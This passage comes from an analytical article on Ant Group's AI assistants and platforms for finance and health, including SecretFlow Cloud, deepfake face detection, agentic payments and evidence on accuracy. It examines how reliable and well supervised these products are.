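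MYBank launched Cuckoo at the conference, a system that forecasts the cash flows of small businesses so that wealth managers can estimate when these customers will invest or withdraw money. Its performance is easier to check because the bank can compare each forecast with the withdrawals that follow.

### The AI Healthcare Manager

Ant's third assistant offered more than 30 health services, including doctor recommendations, directions inside hospitals, explanations of test results and personalised medical advice. More than 20 providers supported it, including Renji Hospital in Shanghai. Bad directions would make a patient late, but a patient wrongly told that a blood test is normal may put off treatment for months. Ant did not say in its announcement which provider was responsible for which service, or whether a doctor reviewed the medical advice.

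TechNode reported that Baichuan AI, a Beijing company that also spoke at the conference, had recruited senior doctors from 100 leading hospitals to add medical knowledge to its model by labelling data. Labelling can improve what a model learns, but someone still has to test the answers it gives patients.

The closest thing to a result from Ant's own medical work that year comes from a related product, a digital hospital companion called Angel. In the December account, Ant said that Angel had served more than 1,000 healthcare institutions in Zhejiang province and had helped halve the number of enquiries at guidance desks. That reduction is useful if patients found the right department, but enquiries would also fall if some patients gave up asking, so the hospitals would need to count wrong referrals as well.

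### SecretFlow Cloud and the path of one query

Ant announced SecretFlow Cloud in July 2024, and its subsidiary Ant Cryptographic Computing Technologies presented the platform at the conference on 6 September. It lets companies use language models on rented computers without showing their data to whoever runs those computers. Many firms instead keep their data private by running a model on their own machines, as Xu Dongliang of Du Xiaoman had proposed in 2023. Wei Tao, Ant's chief technology security officer, argued in a release carried by the Italian news agency ANSA that this approach costs more and can make the service slower and worse.

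The platform relies on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer's hardware that other programs, and even the machine's operator, are not supposed to be able to read. Suppose a wealth manager wants a model to review a client's savings. In a typical system of this kind, the query travels as follows:

1. The manager's software asks the remote computer to prove what it is running. The sealed area returns a signed description of its hardware and software, and the manager's software compares this with what it expects. The procedure is called remote attestation.
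2. If the two match, the manager's software encrypts the query with a key that it shares only with the sealed area. Anyone who intercepts the message sees meaningless characters.
3. The sealed area decrypts the query and runs the model on it. The model's owner has also uploaded the model in encrypted form, so the cloud operator cannot copy it.
4. The sealed area encrypts the answer and sends it back, and the manager's software decrypts it.

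This protects the client's details from the cloud operator, the cloud's other customers and any hacker who breaks into the host computer. It also protects the model's owner against theft. Ant's version lets graphics processors, the chips that do most of a language model's computation, operate inside the sealed area. Ant said this greatly narrowed the gap in cost and speed between protected and ordinary use, but did not give the size of the gap in the release. It also said a company could have a model ready for secure use in as little as ten minutes.

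Wei told the conference that older methods protect single calculations but do not adequately protect data that passes through many steps, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Ant Group launches secure computing platform at Shanghai conference* (2024). An insurer might combine its records with a hospital's, train a model on them and put questions to it. If the data is readable between any two of these steps, someone can steal it. SecretFlow Cloud is meant to keep the data protected throughout. Access depends on who holds the keys, so they must be handled carefully, and users still have to trust the makers of the hardware. The system also cannot protect a manager whose laptop is infected, because the query is readable there before it is encrypted and the answer is readable after it is decrypted.

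Encryption delivers the model's answer intact, whether or not it is true. If the model gives a fund's annual fee as 0.15% when it is 1.5%, the manager will decrypt "0.15%". Attestation can confirm that the expected model produced the figure, but not that the figure is correct. Secrecy can even make errors harder to find, because a cloud operator who cannot read the answers cannot notice the same mistake in many of them. Someone with permission to read a sample has to check for such errors.

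The technology may indirectly make AI answers more accurate. A hospital that trusts the protection may contribute records it would otherwise withhold, and a model trained on them may give better answers. Wei expected the technology to unlock specialist data, much as Jing had in March, and Ant's July release repeated Jing's comparison with turning on a tap. Ant offered SecretFlow Cloud to businesses, and its announcements do not connect the platform with Zhixiaobao or Maxiaocai.

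### Detecting swapped faces

Many banks and payment companies confirm a customer's identity with a face scan. A criminal may try to pass the scan with a deepfake, which is an image, video or recording that AI has forged or altered. At one session, the audience watched the face of the science blogger Bi Dao turn into Harry Potter's and back. Bi found the result unnervingly convincing and warned that criminals could use face swaps for financial fraud.

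At the conference, more than ten institutions jointly issued a standard for detecting fake digital faces in finance. Huanqiu's *外滩大会今日闭幕 30余项AI新成果在会上首次发布* (2024) gives its title as *虚假数字人脸检测金融应用技术规范* (roughly, "Technical specification for detecting fake digital faces in financial applications") and calls it the first of its kind in China. The standard gives institutions a common basis for testing detectors. The organisers also ran a deepfake detection contest, one of two tracks in an AI competition that drew over 7,000 teams from more than 20 countries, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intl teams crowned in 2024 Inclusion's first AI innovation competition* (2024). Yao Weibin, who helped set the contest's problems and was technical director of the identity-checking company ZOLOZ, said that forgery techniques kept changing and defences had to keep up.

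Deepfake detection is easier to test than financial advice because the people who prepare the test know which faces are fake. But a detector that scores well can still flag far more honest customers than criminals, because almost all customers are honest. Suppose one face scan in 10,000 is a forgery, and a detector catches 99% of forgeries but wrongly flags 1% of real faces. In a million scans, it would flag 99 of the 100 forgeries and 9,999 genuine customers. A bank that blocked everyone flagged would turn away about 100 honest people for each criminal, so it would need a quick second check.

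## 2025 and 2026: Jing as chairman and the later record of Ant's assistants

### A new chief executive

Ant announced on 8 December 2024, while celebrating its 20th anniversary, that Cyril Han would become chief executive the following March and that Jing would remain chairman. Chen reported that Jack Ma made a rare appearance at the celebration and told staff that AI would bring changes "far beyond the imagination". Jing was still chairman in June 2026, when he planted rice outside Hangzhou with Ma and several Alibaba executives, according to DIGITIMES's *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence* (2026).

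Han became Ant's main voice at the Inclusion Conference. Press reports of the 2025 and 2026 editions quote him at length, but no speech by Jing at either is known. Jing may have spoken at a smaller session, since the 2025 event had 550 guests, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global voices gather in Shanghai as Inclusion Conference opens* (2025). His known statements on AI from this period come mostly from three other events, all in November 2025.

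### Jing in Hong Kong, Singapore and Beijing

At Hong Kong FinTech Week on 3 November, Jing said language models suited finance because financial products are abstract and complex, so firms depend on words to describe them and to deal with customers. Huanqiu reported that he expected generative AI to affect everything from the back office to customer service. He expected every bank customer to soon have a personal relationship manager run by an AI agent, which would answer questions and give tailored advice around the clock at the lowest cost.

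This goes further than his 2023 forecast that the models would first replace work in customer operations, marketing and sales. He promised that the AI manager would be low-cost and always available, but the report has nothing on how often it would be right. Finance suits language models because it depends on words, but that dependence also makes their errors costly. Someone buying a fund can't try it on like a jacket and has little to go on except the description.

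Jing's other theme was tokenisation, which means representing an asset or a bank deposit as a digital token on a blockchain so that it can change hands at any hour. He said the trend was "not for speculation" but for regulated institutions working within official policy, according to TechNode (2025). He also praised Hong Kong's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. One sandbox project had settled payments between branches of a single global bank in 2024 and between different banks a year later. Ant had also joined the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's sandbox for generative AI, where it worked on agents for banks and on risk management.

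Jing spoke about risk more directly on a panel at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 14 November. He said of new technology that "we cannot shy away from it", and that the right way was to gain its benefits "while keeping in mind the potential risks and challenges". Fintech News Singapore reported much of what he said but left out this passage, which is included in the press release from Ant International (2025), the Singapore-based payments company that became independent in 2024. Jing did not name any risks in the quoted remarks. His example of managing them was again the sandbox, which he said had helped the company improve products before releasing them.

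In the Singapore release, Ant International also said that Antom Copilot, its assistant for merchants, had raised their success rate in chargebacks by three percentage points and cut the time to resolve them by 46%. A chargeback is a card payment that the customer disputes, and successes can be counted because each dispute is decided for one side. However, the release does not include the starting rate, and a higher success rate is welcome only if the merchants were in the right.

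The third event was a symposium in Beijing on 22 November for the tenth anniversary of Peking University's Institute of Digital Finance. Peking University BiMBA's *Digital Financial Innovation in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the date, and the university published a fuller summary of Jing's keynote in February 2026 as *Digital Finance in Practice & Future Outlook*. Jing argued that digital finance in China depended on regulatory guidance, market innovation and academic support working together. He said regulators should leave some room for new technology, while institutions should guard against risk and protect consumers. He gave financial regulation part of the credit for China's success in digital payments, whereas Ma had treated it mainly as an obstacle to innovation five years earlier.

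Yi Gang, who was governor of the central bank when Ma made that speech, also gave a keynote at the symposium. He said that digital finance was still fundamentally a financial activity and that its healthy development depended on protecting privacy. He also said that companies should collect only the data they need and obtain consent openly.

Privacy-preserving computation was prominent in Jing's remarks in 2023 and March 2024 but is absent from the accounts of his three speeches in November 2025. Blockchain, smart contracts and the digital yuan still appear, now as ways for AI agents to settle payments with one another. Hallucination is also absent from the accounts. Jing came closest to discussing accuracy in Singapore, where he highlighted Falcon, a model that forecasts foreign exchange needs and cash flow. The company said Falcon had made forecasts significantly more accurate but did not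 say by how much.

### When the agent pays

In Beijing, Jing divided the development of "agentic commerce", in which AI agents buy and sell on people's behalf, into four stages:

1. The AI recommends and the user decides, which he called "Copilot".
2. The AI acts alone within limits that the user has authorised, or "Autopilot".
3. An agent that deals with the customer coordinates several others to complete a task.
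4. Agents become "living entities" that are part of both the physical and digital worlds.

The last stage is speculative, and the summary gives no dates for any stage. The step from the first stage to the second matters most for trust. If an assistant wrongly suggests moving 20,000 yuan into a risky fund, a customer at the first stage can refuse, but at the second stage the money may move before she notices. A limit of 500 yuan per transaction would reduce her loss on each mistake, but it would not improve the choice of fund, and the agent could repeat the mistake many times.

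At a round table at the Inclusion Conference on 10 September 2026, Han set out what such payments would require. According to ifeng's *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：做智能体商业爆发的“催化剂”* (2026), he began with authorisation that makes clear what the user allows the agent to do. Banks and payment companies already verify the identity of customers and merchants, and Han wanted them to verify agents too ("know your agent"). A personal agent would also need a way to judge whether a merchant's agent could do the job. He also called for fraud protection and records that would let people trace responsibility after something went wrong.

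The check on merchants' agents addresses a gap from 2024, when Ant let merchants build agents for Zhixiaobao without describing any review of them. But ifeng does not report what the check would involve or who would carry it out.

Han gave four possible causes of a failed transaction: the customer gave the wrong instruction, her agent misunderstood it, the message changed on its way to the seller, or the seller made a mistake. If a customer ends up with a train ticket she cannot return, a complete record could show which of these happened. It would not determine who should pay if her request was ambiguous and the agent made a reasonable guess. In his keynote the next day, Han listed authorisation, risk control and responsibility among the questions the industry still had to answer, according to Sina's *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：智能体商业的ChatGPT时刻已经到来* (2026).

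Ant's demonstration was more cautious than the term "Autopilot" suggests. Visitors to the exhibition could tell A Bao (also written Abao), Alipay's new assistant, to order an iced Americano every morning at eight. Zhao Wei reported in the Beijing Review (*Shanghai conference explores how AI can generate growth*, 2026) that the agent would remember the request and schedule the order, but would ask for confirmation before paying, so it was still at Jing's first stage when it came to payment.

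Ant reorganised itself around this business later that month. Yicai's *Ant Restructures Alipay to Speed Up Agentic Commerce Layout* (2026) reported that it merged Alipay, its digital payments unit and its credit-scoring unit, Zhima Credit, under Wu Minzhi. In late November, at the launch of an assistant for cars, Wu said that whether users could trust AI ultimately depended on a reliable platform to carry out its tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *New Alipay President Says AI Is Shifting From Chatbots to Action* (2026). A reliable platform can ensure that a payment reaches the merchant the agent chose, but the agent may have chosen the wrong merchant.

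### Han on doctors and on ordinary people

Han came closest to the case for professional-grade AI in a panel discussion at the 2025 conference, where he said that specialised AI had a value that general models could not replace. Using health care as his example, he said that such a system, at its best, would give personal advice based on knowledge of the patient and help carry it out, like a professional doctor. But he thought AI could not yet replace doctors and should assist them for now. Xinmin Evening News reported that he told Ant not to worry about revenue from medical AI for a year or two and to concentrate on the difficulties of high-quality data, professional ability with fewer hallucinations, and medical ethics.

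These remarks are more specific about error than anything in the accounts of Jing's speeches. In a separate speech at the same conference, Han called compliance the lifeblood of innovation and promised that Ant would never issue virtual currency (Chen Junjun, 2025, *Ant's CEO Vows Chinese Fintech Giant Won't Issue Virtual Coins*).

Ant's Wang Lei made a similar point about finance in December 2025, saying that the first task was to build a system that suppresses hallucinations. Wang also said that open foundation models had cut the time needed to update a specialised model from several months to two weeks, according to Wallstreetcn's *Ant Group's Wang Lei* (2025). Faster updates help with outdated financial information, which had worried speakers in 2023. But customers can soon be using a newer version than the one tested, so testers would have to repeat their work with each major update.

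Han told a forum on 9 September 2026 that the value of AI must ultimately be judged by real economic growth, and partly by how many people feel they have gained from it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta alone planned to invest more than $700 billion that year, he said, but the boost from such spending would be temporary unless it led to lasting output. He said companies therefore had to use AI to create new services and demand, not just to cut costs. The Yangtse Evening Post (2026) reported that he also discussed proposals to reserve some jobs for humans. He found this reasonable for work with ethical responsibility, such as court rulings, but thought that protecting all existing jobs would harm productivity. He preferred training and better social protection.

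Caijing's *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：AI经济不能只靠资本投入，要创造新供给、激活新需求* (2026) adds that Han promised to help build "open, trustworthy" infrastructure for commerce between agents. His promise resembles Jing's 2023 plan for technology that other businesses would use, but it centres on agents.

Han's two measures are sensible for an economy but poor at finding errors in an individual product. A health assistant could reassure millions of people and add to growth while missing a small number of serious illnesses. The patients with those illnesses might feel they had gained from it until they got worse.

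### Users of the assistants

In a joint message in Ant's 2024 sustainability report, published on 30 June 2025, Jing and Han wrote that AI would let the company do more for small businesses and individuals. Ant's three assistants for health, finance and everyday life had together served more than 130 million users, 43% of them in smaller cities. The health assistant had served over 70 million by June 2025, according to Huanqiu. Both totals are cumulative and include people who tried an assistant once and never came back, so they are not comparable with the 70 million monthly users Ant claimed for Maxiaocai in August 2024.

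Ant released a separate health app that same month, called AQ, or Afu (阿福) in Chinese. Nearly a million doctors accepted bookings or online consultations through it, and almost 200 senior specialists had AI versions of themselves that answered questions at any hour. One of these, built for the Hangzhou sleep specialist Mao Hongjing, had answered two million people with insomnia. The app passed 100 million users around Chinese New Year 2026, according to Ant Group.

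In September 2026, Han said that 55% of Afu's users lived in smaller cities and nearly 30% were elderly. About a sixth of consultations took place between midnight and 6 a.m., an hourly rate about 60% of that during the rest of the day. This is good evidence that people use Afu when most clinics are closed, which also means that many of them cannot easily check the answer with a doctor at the time.

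Maxiaocai was still in use in mid-2025, and Ant said that it could monitor the market for customers and analyse their funds. Ant also published some of the few figures on outcomes for its users. Customers who had used Maxiaocai in depth had asset allocations that were 5% more reasonable than those of customers who had not used it, and frequent trading was 60% less common among them. Trading less often can save fees, so this may be a benefit. But Ant did not explain how it measured a reasonable allocation, and people who seek detailed advice may already be more patient investors. Ant could test whether the service caused the differences by offering it to a random half of a group of new customers and comparing both halves a year later.

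Zhixiaobao appears less often in later reports. Reports on Alipay in 2026 feature A Bao, which users open by swiping right in the app and which began in invitation-only testing, according to BCCCI's *Alipay launches AI version to reinvent China's super app*. A Bao does much of the work that Ant had given to Zhixiaobao in 2024, though Ant may not have formally retired the older name. In October 2026, Ant was also testing a version of its general assistant, LingGuang, that had long-term memory and could carry out tasks on its own initiative, according to TechNode's *Ant Group tests personal-agent upgrade for its LingGuang AI assistant* (2026). Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but an assistant that remembers a wrong allergy or income may repeat the error in every later answer.

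### Evidence on accuracy

The strongest evidence for Afu's accuracy is an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Ant's partner in the 2024 report on trustworthy models. Huanqiu reported in March 2026 that Afu's language model had passed the academy's medicine and health assessment. Unlike Fin-Eval, this test came from outside Ant. But a pass does not show how often the model was wrong, and a test of the model may miss faults in the app, such as misreading a photograph of a lab report.

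The same article says that health apps of this kind used to work like medical search engines but now ask follow-up questions as a doctor would. A Beijing man with a sore throat told the reporter that his app had asked how long he had been ill, whether he had a fever and what illnesses he had had before. It then suggested possible causes and told him to see a doctor if the symptoms lasted or got worse. This procedure is sensible, but a sore throat is an easy case, and the article does not name the app.

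Such tools are weakest on hard cases. *Thinking about AI to diagnose symptoms?*, from the American hospital group Mayo Clinic, warns that public AI tools can miss emergencies, sound too urgent, or sound very sure when they are wrong. The warning is general and does not mention Afu. An app could avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone with chest pain to hospital, but it would then frighten many people with indigestion. A useful test would therefore report both missed emergencies and false alarms, and include elderly users who describe their symptoms vaguely.

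There are no known independent tests of the advice that Afu or Maxiaocai gives customers, and no known regulatory findings or documented complaints about it. The 2023 fine concerned Ant's earlier conduct. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who delays treatment or an investor who loses money may never trace the harm to an assistant's answer.

There has been no specific accusation, and Ant has no specific reply on record. Its general answer is human supervision. According to Zhao, Afu gives the first response and doctors review it, while people make the diagnoses and decisions. This would be a strong safeguard if it covered every answer, but the workload would be large. If 1% of 100 million users each asked one question a day and a doctor spent one minute on each answer, the reviews would require about 2,100 doctors working eight hours a day. Ant has nearly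 a million doctors on the platform, so this is possible, but Zhao does not say in the article what share of answers doctors review or whether they do so before the patient reads them.
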